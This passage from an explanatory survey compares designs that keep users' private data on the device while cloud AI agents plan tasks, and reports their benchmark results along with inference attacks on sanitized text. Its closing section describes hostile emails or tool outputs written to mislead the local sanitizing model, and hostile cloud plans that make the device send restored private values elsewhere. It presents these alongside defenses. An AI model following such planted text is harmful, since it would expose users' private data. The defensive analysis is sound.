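3. It replaces exact values with broad ones. A file's size becomes small, medium or large, and its date becomes today, recent or stale.
4. It enters what is left in a standard form that has no space for free text.

Alice's bank statement might become "artifact_1," described as a recent, highly sensitive bank statement that contains amounts and dates. The cloud model would receive that description, but not her balance, her employer or the file's name.

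The standard form prevents more of the leakage than the redaction does. When the researchers turned redaction off, the cloud model still received none of the sensitive items in the test files, because the form had no fields for them.

The cloud model also receives a list of operations the device can perform, such as comparing two files or extracting figures from one. Its plan specifies which operation to run on which item. A program on the device, called the gatekeeper, checks each step, asks the user about risky ones, and runs the rest on the real files. It then puts the result through the last three stages before sending it back. In one example, a developer wants a security review of some login code and a comparison with the payment code. The cloud model can request an audit of each file and a comparison of the findings without reading any code.

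Several vague details can still add up to a precise description. The gatekeeper therefore keeps a disclosure budget for each object and releases new details only if

*B* + Δ ≤ *τ*

where *B* is the cost of everything the device has already disclosed about the object, Δ is the cost of the new details, and *τ* is the object's limit. A general type such as "document" costs 0.5 and a specific one such as "bank statement" costs 2. The date range costs 0.5, the sensitivity rating costs 1, and so does each label for the contents. The description of Alice's statement above would therefore cost 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 6. Linking the statement to her landlord's message would add 3, because relationships between files are especially revealing. Repeating a detail costs nothing. These costs are estimates, so the budget is a practical limit and not a full mathematical guarantee.

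The researchers tested PlanTwin on 60 artificial tasks, mostly technical ones such as debugging, database work and document review. A plan scored 1 if it contained exactly the operations they expected, and lower if it left some out or added others.

| Cloud model | Full data | Pattern redaction | PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 |
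| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 |
| Sensitive items sent | 100% | 16.5% | 0% |

The paper's summary reports a quality loss of less than 2.2 percent, but that figure covers only the redaction and generalization stages. Compared with using the full data, the loss was about 4 percent for Kimi and 17 percent for Gemini. Pattern redaction produced better plans than PlanTwin with three of the four models, but in coding tasks it missed 88 percent of the sensitive items, such as passwords inside database addresses.

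Small local models planned much worse, with a best score of 0.567. They were a weak baseline, though, because the largest had only 9 billion parameters and a simple set of handwritten rules scored higher, at 0.653.

All of these scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether the tasks were completed. A perfect plan for Alice would be to extract the balance and the rent and subtract one from the other, but her laptop would still have to find the right two numbers in the documents.

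### How much should each tool do?

The choice of tools affects both privacy and the quality of the plan. If Alice's laptop offered only one tool, which answered questions about her finances, the cloud model would receive very little of her data but would have nothing to plan. With a tool that read one line of a document, the cloud model could plan in great detail, but it could also retrieve the whole statement line by line. *PlanTwin* calls this the granularity problem and recommends tools in between, such as one that audits a whole file for security flaws. For Alice, such a tool might find the closing balance.

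The researchers didn't compare sets of tools, but they did vary the budget, which shows how much detail the planner needs. The score was 0.513 with a quarter of the usual budget, 0.639 with half, and 0.801 with three-quarters, which was as good as the full budget.

They also ran 58 tasks in a row without resetting the budgets. The average score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but the coding score fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because the coding tasks kept returning to the same files. Someone who asks about the same bank account every week could have a similar problem, since the files an agent uses most reach their limits first. Resetting the budgets would fix this, but it would also let the provider collect more details after each reset.

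### Sending one narrow question

PrivScope, the system that Seeam and colleagues built, puts a local model in charge and uses the cloud model only for searches. In their running example, the user wants a dental appointment, and the local model drafts a search request that includes the exact address, insurance numbers, free times and previous dentists. PrivScope reduces the draft before it leaves the device:

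1. Software splits the draft into separate details. It moves phone numbers, insurance member numbers and payment details to a private table on the device. The insurer's name can stay, because it affects which dentists are suitable.
2. The local model decides which of the remaining details the search needs. A detail from an earlier task can go to the cloud only if the user's request depends on it, as when someone asks for a different dentist from last time. If the software can't trace a detail to the request or to stored data, it keeps that detail on the device.
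3. The software makes the surviving details less specific. For example, the cloud model might receive the user's city and "dental concern" in place of the street address and "tooth pain."
4. The cloud model returns a list of dentists. The device ranks them by distance from the real address, checks them against the insurance plan and the calendar, and fills in the booking form.

The third step needs a rule for how vague each detail can be. Seeam and colleagues set the rule in advance with sample tasks, starting with the vaguest version and adding detail until the cloud model's answer was usable. A user's device then sends one request at the chosen level of detail, without experimenting on the user's data.

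PrivScope was tested on 100 medical-booking tasks, using three cloud models and a 3-billion-parameter model running on a laptop. A task counted as successful if the cloud model's reply contained something the user could act on.

| Protection | Tasks that leaked a sensitive fact | Success, GPT-4o mini | Success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 87% | 89% | 9% |
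| PrivScope | 88% | 82% | 84% | 17% |
| Presidio | 94% | 73% | 63% | 1% |
| Rewriting by the local model | 97% | 86% | 85% | 6% |

Claude Haiku did badly even without protection because it often gave general advice instead of naming providers. With the other two models, PrivScope lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points.

PrivScope cut the leakage of facts in the user's saved profile from 17.7 percent to zero. But 88 percent of tasks still leaked at least one sensitive fact, and the average share leaked per task fell only from 81.2 to 56 percent. This is probably mainly because the test required every request to spell out the user's sensitive facts. PrivScope is therefore much better at withholding facts the agent adds than facts the user types.

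The success rates also don't capture some of the loss. With PrivScope, GPT-4o mini's lists contained only 54 percent of the providers it had suggested without protection, and Gemini's contained 70 percent. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between answers, but a vague location can also keep the most convenient dentist off the list, and the laptop can only rank the dentists it receives.

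PrivScope took about three seconds per request on a MacBook with 16 GB of memory, a small delay for an errand. Its greater limitation is that it handles only tasks where the cloud model looks for options.

### Letting the cloud model write a program

Radovič and colleagues designed an agent around small models' ability to answer narrow questions. The cloud model receives the user's request and a description of the available apps, then writes a complete program. The device runs the program on the real data. Wherever the program needs to interpret text, it calls a small local model, which answers one question with a value of a specified type, such as a number.

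In one of their examples, a user owes a friend named Kristin money for groceries. The agent has to find the amount in their text messages, pay her, and text her to confirm. The cloud model's program had 17 steps, and 16 of them were ordinary code for jobs such as looking up Kristin's contact details and making the payment. The remaining step used the local model to find the amount owed in the messages. A typical cloud agent would have uploaded the whole conversation to find it.

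Alice's question would work the same way. The program would find her latest statement, use the local model to extract the closing balance, find the rent in her messages and subtract it from the balance. The provider would learn that Alice is wondering about her rent, but wouldn't receive her statement or her messages.

The drawback is that the cloud model writes the program before any of the data has been read. Radovič and colleagues compared their design with an ordinary cloud agent, which reads the result of every step, and with programs that had no local model to call. They used AppWorld's simulated apps and a 9-billion-parameter local model.

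| Cloud model, standard tasks | Cloud agent | Program alone | Program with local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 59.5% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 3.5, 122 billion parameters | 57.1% | 42.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion parameters | 81.0% | 45.8% | 60.7% |

The local model helped in every case, but the programs still solved 5 to 21 percentage points fewer tasks than the cloud agent. On harder tasks, the best cloud agent solved 59.2 percent, and programs written by the same model solved 41.5 percent.

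The local model can be very small. A version with 2 billion parameters did about as well as one with 9 billion, and a model that size takes up only about 1 GB at 4 bits per parameter. This is the best argument for the design, because it could let a phone use a capable agent that it couldn't run by itself.

The argument for writing programs in the cloud is weaker for someone with a good workstation. The 27-billion-parameter model that wrote the best programs can run on such a machine, where it could act as the whole agent and send nothing to the cloud. Using the cloud makes more sense when the model is too large for the user's hardware, but Radovič and colleagues tested only Qwen models, not the leading closed ones.

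When a program fails, the device sends the error message to the cloud model, which can try again up to four times. Private data can leave the device during the task only through these error messages. The researchers examined 2,917 errors from the harder tasks and found messages, notes or file contents in 12 of them, or 0.4 percent. Most of the others revealed less, such as a time or the fact that a file didn't exist.

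That rate is low, but it depends on the provider being honest. A dishonest provider could write a program that puts Alice's bank statement into an error message. Radovič and colleagues plan to have the local model sanitize error messages, which would help prevent accidental leaks and might stop some attacks.

Uninformative error messages also explain part of the lower success rate. When the local model couldn't find the requested information, the next program produced the same kind of error 56 percent of the time. A fuller explanation would help the cloud model fix the program, but it might have to describe the private data.

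Retrying can also repeat actions that already succeeded. If a program pays Kristin and then fails while sending the text, a second attempt could pay her again. In the tests, changes left behind by failed attempts lowered the success rate by no more than 1.8 percentage points. A real user would care more about paying twice than about that drop, so a program that moves money should check what earlier attempts already did.

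The design also assumes that the request itself contains nothing private. Alice's question about rent is fairly harmless, but a question about her HIV medication would go to the provider as she typed it. The device could sanitize the request first.

### Cloud memory with placeholders

Many memory services keep an assistant's notes about Alice in the cloud. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces personal data in such notes with typed placeholders. If Alice mentions her landlord's email address, her device replaces it with EMAIL_1 and saves the real address in a local database. The cloud service stores only that the landlord's address is EMAIL_1. When the service uses EMAIL_1 in a message it drafts weeks later, the device puts the real address back.

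MemPrivacy sorts personal information into four levels, and the user decides which ones to hide:

| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preferences that don't identify anyone | Favorite food, writing style |
| 2 | Details that can identify or locate a person | Name, email address, home address |
| 3 | Details that could cause serious harm | Medical records, finances |
| 4 | Secrets that someone could use immediately | Passwords, access keys |

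The first level always stays readable, because a memory service that didn't know Alice's tastes would be of little use to her.

Chen and colleagues trained small models to find items at the other three levels, using conversations with 160 invented users. They tested the models on conversations with 40 more and on an existing set of conversations. The scores below combine the share of items a model found with the share of its findings that were right, and give partial credit when it misjudged an item's boundaries, level or type.

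| Detector | New test conversations | Existing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| MemPrivacy, 4 billion parameters | 86.0% | 94.5% |
| MemPrivacy, 0.6 billion parameters | 84.7% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.0% | 88.1% |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 35.5% | 85.3% |

A model small enough for a phone therefore did better than much larger cloud models. The comparison on the new conversations favors MemPrivacy, since Chen and colleagues trained it on the same kind of data with the same definitions of what is private. Privacy Filter recognizes only eight categories and seemed weaker in Chinese, the language of half the conversations. MemPrivacy's lead is smaller on the existing conversations, which are a fairer test.

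Chen and colleagues tested the effect on memory by having GPT-4.1 answer questions about earlier conversations through three memory services. They report that placeholders reduced answer quality by at most 1.6 percent. The method suits such questions well because the device can restore an address or appointment exactly. Advice is harder to handle this way, because if the device hid Alice's nut allergy, the cloud model might suggest a cake with almonds.

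A missed item also matters more in stored memory than in a single request, because the service may keep it for years. The existing conversations contained about 119 private items per user. If MemPrivacy missed 5 percent of them, about 6 per user would stay readable in the cloud.

The placeholders have to stay the same for as long as the memory lasts, so if Alice loses her laptop and has no backup of the database, the cloud service's notes about EMAIL_1 become useless. Keeping the placeholders the same also lets the provider collect facts about the person behind EMAIL_1 over many months. PlanTwin avoids some of this by giving files new random names in each session, but a long-term memory can't do that.

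### Different stand-ins for different tasks

*SplitAgent* (She, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for companies, in which software inside the company cleans documents before a cloud model analyzes them. How it cleans them depends on the task. For a contract review, the software might replace a company's name with COMPANY_A, a payment of $150,000 with AMOUNT_LARGE and a mid-March deadline with DATE_Q1. The cloud model can still tell who owes a large sum and roughly when it is due. For a code review, the software would remove passwords and internal addresses but leave the program's structure unchanged.

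The idea is sensible, since a date that matters in a contract may be irrelevant in a customer complaint, but the evidence for it is weak. In tests on artificial company documents, the SplitAgent paper reports 83.8 percent accuracy for SplitAgent, compared with 73.2 percent for fixed cleaning rules, 92.5 percent when the cloud receives all the data, and 69.2 percent when everything stays on the device. It reports a privacy score of 90.1 percent for SplitAgent and 79.7 percent for fixed rules.

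But the paper's main claims, a 24.1 percent gain in usefulness and a 67 percent cut in leakage, don't match its detailed results. Average usefulness rose from 0.705 with the better of two fixed methods to 0.912, a gain of 29 percent. If leakage is 100 percent minus the privacy score, it fell by about half, from 20.3 to 9.9 percent.

### Perplexity's hybrid compute

On September 1, 2026, the AI search company Perplexity began selling hybrid compute, a feature that splits the work of its agent, Computer, between the cloud and Macs with Apple's own chips. Nuñez (2026) reports in *Your files stay put* that a cloud model breaks the task into parts, does the web research and difficult planning, and delegates work on private files to a smaller model on the Mac.

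Before anything goes to the cloud, a program called the Privacy Gate looks for personal data. It checks tool outputs, memory and logs as well as prompts, according to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026), which draws on a company fact sheet. It would therefore examine Alice's bank statement, which a filter that checks only her prompt would miss. According to Perplexity's website, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*, the system replaces names and account numbers with placeholders and restores them later.

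The user makes the final decision. According to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*, people review what the gate has flagged before the work is divided, and MacStories notes that they can still send it to the cloud. This respects the user's judgment but also depends on it. Matt Robb had given Muse an "always allow" permission and was surprised by what it then disclosed.

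Outsiders can check some of this. Perplexity has published a classifier for personal data that runs on Apple's chips. According to its model page, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, the classifier has about 600 million parameters, labels private words, and judges whether a conversation as a whole is sensitive. Anyone can download it and measure what it misses. Nuñez reports that companies using hybrid compute can also inspect a record of what left each device.

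For other parts, the only evidence is the company's word. Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, told reporters that the private part of a task runs entirely on the Mac and that "none of those tokens go to the cloud." In Perplexity's demonstration, a lawyer's agent worked on confidential files and sent out only anonymized legal questions. But a demonstration can't establish how often the gate fails, and a cloud model that directs a task has to receive some information about the results. In Han and Saikumar's tests, a cloud-led agent without a sanitizer exposed 71 percent of the sensitive items. A similar count for hybrid compute would be the best test of Staff's claim.

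The released product differs from the one Perplexity announced. Pulse 2.0's *Perplexity Announces First Hybrid Local-Server Inference Orchestrator For Personal Computer* described a system, developed with Intel, that would arrive in July and divide the work automatically. The September release runs on Macs and asks the user about flagged data. A spokesperson told Nuñez that Perplexity was "not using it for post training" and promised details about consumer accounts later.

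Hardware is another limit. Perplexity recommends its own version of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which would take up about 17.5 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. A Mac with 16 GB would need the smaller Gemma model that Perplexity also offers, which would probably do the private steps less well.

### Matching the design to the errand

The table includes PAAC, which sends the cloud model typed placeholders at every step, for comparison.

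| Design | Who leads | What crosses the boundary | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAAC | Cloud model | Requests and findings with placeholders | Reasoning that depends on the hidden values |
| *PlanTwin* | Cloud model, with a local gatekeeper | Types of files and links between them | File contents, and new details once the budget runs out |
| PrivScope (Seeam and colleagues) | Local model | One shortened search request | Some of the search results |
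| Cloud-written programs (Radovič and colleagues) | Cloud model writes the program, device runs it | The request and any error messages | The chance to change the plan after reading the data |
| MemPrivacy (Chen and colleagues) | Cloud service | Conversations with placeholders, kept long term | Advice that depends on the hidden facts |
| SplitAgent (She) | Cloud model | Documents with stand-ins chosen for the task | Exact names, sums and dates |
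| Hybrid compute (Nuñez) | Cloud model | Whatever the gate passes or the user approves | The stronger model's help with private steps |

A cloud-written program suits Alice's rent question because the steps are predictable and the local model only has to find two numbers. PrivScope suits the search for a dentist, where the cloud model needs little more than a rough location.

Neither approach suits Alice's dispute with her health insurer. The outcome might depend on one sentence in a long letter, and nobody could write the program without knowing what the letter says. PlanTwin would tell the cloud model only that the letter exists, so the small model on her laptop would have to interpret it. Replacing Alice's name and policy number with placeholders would let the stronger cloud model read the insurer's argument, but the argument itself might describe her illness.

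## What can the provider still learn from sanitized data?

Most tests of sanitizers, including those by Yuan and colleagues, search for exact strings. The resulting leakage rate measures what a sanitizer missed, but an item counts as safe once its original wording is gone, even though a reader can often infer it from the rest of the text.

Suppose Alice's upstairs neighbor has come home from the hospital, and Alice asks her agent to organize rides to a clinic. Her laptop replaces every name before anything leaves the device. Over the course of the task, the cloud model still receives these details:

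| What the cloud model receives | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| PERSON_1 needs a ride to CLINIC_1 every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and a ride home four hours later | Dialysis, and so kidney failure |
| PERSON_1 can't drive since retiring as conductor of the town orchestra | One particular person |
| The agent opens LETTER_1 from the clinic, cancels PERSON_1's vacation, then drafts a message to DAUGHTER_1 | Bad news in the letter |

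A search for the names or the letter's text would find nothing, so the leakage rate would be zero. But many dialysis patients are treated for about four hours three times a week, and few other treatments follow that schedule. The provider probably knows Alice's town from her billing address, and the town is unlikely to have many retired conductors. In the last row, the order of the tool calls reveals the news without any text from the letter.

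A better detector could remove the neighbor's former job, which the task doesn't require, but it would have to leave the days and times, which the agent needs to book rides. If the provider can realistically identify the neighbor from the remaining text, that text is still legally personal data in the provider's hands.

### Matching a sanitized record to a person

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much an attacker could learn from sanitized records with a little outside knowledge. They used patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, and conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The test worked as follows:

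1. A language model split each original record into separate claims, each containing one piece of information.
2. The attacker received three of a person's claims, chosen at random and reworded. They stood for what an acquaintance might know or what someone could find on social media.
3. Search software compared each claim with the sanitized records by meaning. The record that matched the most claims became the attacker's guess.
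4. A language model compared that record with the original and scored how much of the original information it still gave away.

A commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure cloud service failed to protect 74 percent of the information in the medical records. Xin and colleagues also tested synthetic records, which a model generates to imitate real ones. Without additional protection, these still revealed 48 percent of the information.

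The 74 percent is a share of information, not of patients identified. Much of a medical case consists of symptoms and test results, which a tool for removing identifiers isn't designed to hide. The tool may therefore have worked as designed and still failed to stop someone who already knew three facts about the patient. Those facts came from the record itself, which made matching easier than it would be with imprecise, secondhand knowledge. But a better attack could recover more, so Xin and colleagues treat their leakage figures as minimums.

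Alice's provider can already identify her by her account, so matching matters more for the other people in her documents. If the neighbor uses the same provider and has asked it about dialysis diets, the provider could in principle match those questions to the facts about the neighbor in Alice's documents.

### Recovering a value and guessing what it means

Seeam and colleagues also tested whether a language model, acting as an attacker, could recover the user's private details from only the text that left the device in their 100 invented medical-booking tasks. A second model checked the attacker's answers.

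| Protection | Private details recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Rewriting by a local model | 39.6% |
| Presidio | 29.3% |
| PrivScope | 23.1% |

PrivScope, which sends the cloud a shortened and less specific request, cut the attacker's success by almost two-thirds. It beat Presidio, a much simpler tool, by only about 6 percentage points. In a separate test with five local models, recovery stayed between 19.4 and 23.8 percent with PrivScope but ranged from 43.4 to 65.2 percent with rewriting. PrivScope's protection therefore depends less on the choice of local model than that of rewriting.

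A provider could learn more than the attack's score of 23.1 percent indicates. In the same tasks, PrivScope's requests still contained an average of 56 percent of the listed sensitive facts, either word for word or in equally specific terms. An attacker who copied those facts should have scored much higher than 23.1 percent on the same list. Either the attack used a different list, or the attacker missed facts that were stated in the requests. The comparison between methods is probably more reliable than the scores.

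*PromptGraph* separates two kinds of attack that the figures above combine. In a recovery attack, the provider tries to reconstruct the exact hidden value, such as the name of a medicine. In an attribute-inference attack, it only tries to work out what kind of sensitive fact the text contains or what that fact means, such as that the user has a chronic illness. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B as the cloud model, and results with two other models differed from these by less than 2 percentage points.

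| Sanitizer | Exact value recovered | Attribute inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern masking | 8.7% | 70.0% |
| HaS, which hides named items and restores them later | 28.3% | 70.5% |
| ProSan, which weighs privacy against each word's importance | 9.4% | 61.2% |
| InferDPT, which makes random changes to the text | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| PromptGraph | 4.5% | 34.7% |

With pattern masking, an attacker could recover fewer than one in ten of the exact values but still inferred the attribute 70 percent of the time. A test that searches only for exact strings would miss this weakness.

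PromptGraph does better because it also hides ordinary words that reveal sensitive information. It divides a prompt into short passages and scores each one in two ways. Fixed rules give high scores to obvious items such as email addresses. A small model on the device then estimates how strongly the whole text points to a sensitive attribute, and repeats the estimate with one passage hidden. For example, if the text about Alice's neighbor points to an illness with a score of 0.8, which falls to 0.3 without the ride schedule, the schedule scores 0.5 even though it contains no identifier. Each passage keeps the higher of its two scores.

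Hiding every passage with a high score would leave the cloud model with little to work on. PromptGraph therefore also estimates how much each passage helps a reader make sense of another. It looks for the set of passages *S* that gives the highest value of

*F*(*S*) = Σ *Pᵢ* − *λ* Σ *Iᵢⱼ*

where *Pᵢ* is the privacy score of each hidden passage, and *Iᵢⱼ* is the strength of each connection that hiding *S* would break. A higher *λ* gives more weight to usefulness.

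Context that helps the cloud model do its task often helps an attacker too. Removing the score for indirect clues raised exact recovery from 4.5 to 23.3 percent and attribute inference from 34.7 to 55.5 percent, but it also raised the cloud model's score on a programming test from 0.536 to 0.650.

The paper gives no scores for unprotected prompts, so it is hard to judge how much full protection reduces accuracy. With PromptGraph, Llama-3.1-8B answered 24.8 percent of the MedQA questions correctly. These questions have four or five possible answers, so random guessing would score 20 to 25 percent. The other two models got about a third right. Llama's poor result may be due more to the model than to PromptGraph, since the other sanitizers did no better with it.

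Using PromptGraph with an agent would raise two further problems. Its placeholders, such as P1, don't indicate to the cloud model which value is the balance and which is the rent. The tests also used single prompts, whereas each step adds clues to an agent's transcript.

Yuan and colleagues tested whole transcripts, using Gemini 3 Flash as an attacker that tried to recover the values behind PAAC's typed placeholders. It recovered 0.7 percent of the numbers in school math problems, and none of the names in family puzzles or the entities in general-knowledge questions. This is good evidence that a placeholder hides an exact value well. It is of little use for judging attribute inference, because the attacker was asked only for exact values and the puzzles contain almost nothing about real people.

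Yuan and colleagues note that relationships between placeholders can also reveal the values they hide. Suppose the provider knows that REMAINDER equals BALANCE minus RENT. If it finds Alice's rent of $1,000 in an old property listing, and the sanitizer once fails to replace the remainder of $234, the provider can add the two to get her balance of $1,234.

### Can a design limit what the provider guesses?

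These tests show what particular attackers could learn, and a better attacker may learn more. *PlanTwin* instead sets formal goals meant to hold against any attacker, under certain assumptions. In its design, the cloud model plans from a graph that describes the user's files.

The first goal limits the chance that the provider works out which real file an entry in the graph stands for:

Pr[correct guess] ≤ 1/*k* + δ

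Here *k* is the number of files that fit everything the device has disclosed about the entry, and δ is an allowance for outside knowledge. With *k* = 20 and δ = 0.02, a guess succeeds at most 7 percent of the time. If only one file on Alice's laptop fits the description, *k* is 1 and the limit is useless.

The value of δ depends on an assumption about what the provider already knows. The proof uses a number η, which caps how strongly outside knowledge can favor one matching file over another. It also assumes that the matching files are equally likely to begin with. The chance of a correct guess is then at most

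η / (η + *k* − 1)

When η is 1, outside knowledge doesn't help, and the limit for 20 files is 5 percent. The 7 percent limit corresponds to an η of about 1.4. If outside knowledge could make one file 10 times as likely as another, the limit would rise to 10/29, or 34 percent. Alice can't measure η because it depends on information that the provider holds.

PlanTwin also tested how identifying the descriptions are. An attacker saw an entry and tried to pick the matching file from 15 candidates whose properties it knew. Random guessing was right 6.6 percent of the time. Knowing the type of file raised the attacker's accuracy to 33.5 percent, and adding the file's specific role, such as "payment service," raised it to 78.6 percent. With all the disclosed details, accuracy reached 94.1 percent, and it stayed above 88 percent with 30 candidates.

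This test did not use PlanTwin's disclosure budget, which limits how much the device may reveal about each file. The paper reports no such test with the budget on, and instead supports the budget with another proof. According to that proof, if the details disclosed about a file use a total of *B* from the budget, the number of files that fit those details shrinks by a factor of at most *e*^*B*.

That proof has two serious problems. It requires the cost of each detail to be at least the natural logarithm of the number of values that detail can take. In the prototype, disclosing a file's type costs 0.5, which is too low even for a device with only two types of file, since ln 2 is about 0.69. The proof also assumes that each detail divides the files evenly. If Alice has 99 documents and one password store, disclosing that a file is the password store reduces 100 possibilities to one.

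Even a sound version of the guarantee would be weak at the prototype's settings. A basic description of Alice's bank statement uses 6 units of the budget, and *e*⁶ is about 403, so the guarantee would allow the provider to narrow 403 possible files to one. The budget is still a sensible way to slow the release of details, but it doesn't establish that a file is anonymous.

The second goal concerns whether the provider can tell that the same file appears in two sessions:

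ln(Pr[provider reports a match | same file] / Pr[provider reports a match | different files]) ≤ ε

PlanTwin gives each file a new random name in every session, so the provider has to compare descriptions to match files across sessions. If ε is 3, the provider is at most about 20 times as likely to report a match when the files are the same as when they differ. The proof assumes that every possible combination of shared details is equally common, but some combinations are rarer in real files, which makes those files easier to recognize. The provider can also still tell that both sessions belong to Alice, because she uses the same account.

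*PlanTwin* sets no numerical limit for a third risk, inference from structure. Suppose the graph links several clinic letters to an insurer's refusal and a draft appeal. The provider can infer a medical dispute without reading any of them, and the operations the agent requests may confirm it. *PlanTwin* restricts the kinds of links and counts them heavily against its disclosure budget, but acknowledges that removing this leak entirely would make the plans worse. In this example, the cloud model needs the link to know which refusal the appeal answers. The device can list the files an entry might stand for but not everything a group of files might reveal, so a limit would also be hard to define.

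### What does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy is the best-known formal approach to this problem. It adds randomness so that an observer can't be confident which data produced an output. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ask in the Crowd*, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighboring datasets *D* and *D*′ and any set *S* of possible outputs,

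Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Neighboring datasets usually differ in one person's data. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The δ here is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the δ in PlanTwin's first goal. When δ is zero, an ε of 0.1 means that any result is at most 1.11 times as likely with Alice's data as without it. An ε of 8 raises that limit to almost 3,000 times.

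Differential privacy suits statistics about many people, where one person's data should hardly affect the result. An agent's request comes from one person, so researchers often use local differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of any output can differ between two inputs that the person might have sent. With a small ε, which sets a strict limit, the provider should receive much the same thing whether Alice asks about her rent or a cancer diagnosis. That would protect her very well, but the provider couldn't give a useful answer to either question.

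A third version replaces ε with ε times the distance between the two inputs, so the limit loosens as they become less alike. Suppose ε is 0.01 per dollar. A balance of $1,234 and one of $1,244 are $10 apart, so any output is at most 1.11 times as likely for one as for the other. For balances $1,000 apart, the ratio can reach about 22,000. The provider can therefore learn roughly how much money Alice has, but not the exact amount. This may protect her poorly if she mainly wants to hide that she is nearly broke.

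Strong privacy guarantees can make text almost useless. Of the methods that Xin and colleagues tested, synthetic records with differential privacy protected patients best. But a model answering medical questions from these records did worse than it did with no patient notes. Text quality, as scored by GPT-4o, also fell by 36 percent.

A sanitizer that adds noise only to sensitive items damages the data less, but it has to find those items first, and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover any it misses. Yuan and colleagues paired a standard detector with noise and varied ε from 0.5 to 8. The leakage rate for names stayed at about 41 percent, close to the 39.4 percent with plain masking, which suggests that names the detector missed caused most of the leakage.

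The leakage rate for numbers stayed between 23.7 and 25.5 percent, although plain masking with the same detector leaked only 9.7 percent. Items the detector missed can't explain that difference, so the noise step must have let some numbers through, possibly because a random draw sometimes returns the original value.

Preempt, a sanitizer presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, also depends on detection. Yuan and colleagues place it among systems that first find sensitive items, then protect them with calibrated noise or format-preserving encryption. Format-preserving encryption turns a 10-digit account number into another 10-digit number, and only someone with the key can recover the original. It suits values that a model only has to copy. Noise suits values whose approximate size matters, such as a salary in a budgeting question, but it makes the answer less accurate. Neither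 method helps with the neighbor's ride schedule unless the detector recognizes it as sensitive.

### Hiding a real question among false ones

Liu and colleagues try to get by with less noise by mixing the user's question with invented ones. Their system is called DP-SPD. Suppose Alice asks, "Can I pay my rent this month if I need surgery on my knee?" The device handles her question as follows:

1. It splits the question into a beginning and an ending, for example before "if."
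2. It adds noise to the beginning. The noise changes the lists of numbers that represent the words inside a language model, and software can turn the result back into the nearest words.
3. A small local model writes several false endings that fit the noisy beginning, such as "if I need new tires."
4. The device adds noise to all the endings, including the real one, shuffles them and sends them off.
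5. The cloud model answers every version. The device knows the position of the real one, keeps that answer and discards the rest.

The versions share a beginning, so the server can process that part once and reuse the calculations. The local model writes the false endings from only the noisy beginning, so they reveal nothing more about the original.

The guarantee uses distance-based differential privacy, with a small chance of failure. It limits what the provider can learn about the ending, and adding false endings tightens that limit. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of versions, so ten times as many versions tighten it only about threefold.

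Shuffling also improves on noise alone only when there are many false endings. The published formula requires about 170 when ε = 1, the two possible endings are a distance of 1 apart, and the failure chance is 1 in 100,000. Fewer may still confuse a real provider, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. False endings also don't protect the beginning of the question, and the guarantee for the whole question is only as strong as the guarantee for its weaker part.

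Liu and colleagues report that answers to protected text were nearly as useful as answers to unprotected text. They tested the method on tasks such as classifying movie reviews and following written instructions, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and an even older model, BERT. The method suits these tasks well because each needs only one answer.

An agent's task continues after the first answer. If the cloud model returns 20 tool calls for 20 versions of Alice's question, her laptop should carry out only the real one. The next request then contains a real bank statement, so the provider can see which version is real. To hide this, the laptop would have to invent a convincing bank statement or other document for each false version at every step.

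### What if a tool or the provider is hostile?

So far, we have assumed that the provider runs the service correctly and only studies what it receives. But an agent reads web pages and emails from strangers, and some of that text may be written to mislead the local model that decides what to hide. A hostile provider or a faulty cloud model could also return a plan that makes the agent send private data to the wrong place.

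Misleading tool outputs caused almost no extra leakage in Yuan and colleagues' tests, partly because PAAC has two defenses in a row. The local model, acting as judge, can reject suspicious text, and the sanitizer then checks whatever the judge passes on. In the general-knowledge questions, the judge rejected 38 percent of the most difficult messages aimed at it, and the sanitizer hid the private values in another 58 percent.

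PAAC's private table also provides much of the protection, at least for the values already in it, because a misled model can't remove them. In addition, the judge sees only the result of a specific action, so text that doesn't fit that action tends to stand out.

PlanTwin's standard form has no space for free text, so text from a hostile email can't reach the cloud model directly. The email could still mislead a local model into labeling a medical letter as harmless. PlanTwin therefore compares the local model's labels with fixed rules and sends uncertain cases for review. Most of its tests used fixed rules alone for this step.

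A hostile plan is harder to deal with because the device is supposed to restore private values. If the plan contains a message with ACCOUNT_1 in it, the device will normally insert Alice's account number before sending it. *PromptGraph* checks that the placeholder is genuine, which prevents mix-ups and invented placeholders but doesn't establish that the recipient should have the number.

The device therefore also needs rules about destinations and actions. SlotGuard, for instance, restores a file path only if it points to a permitted location. PlanTwin's gatekeeper allows only certain operations for each type of file. If the gatekeeper rejects a step, the device doesn't run it and releases nothing new.

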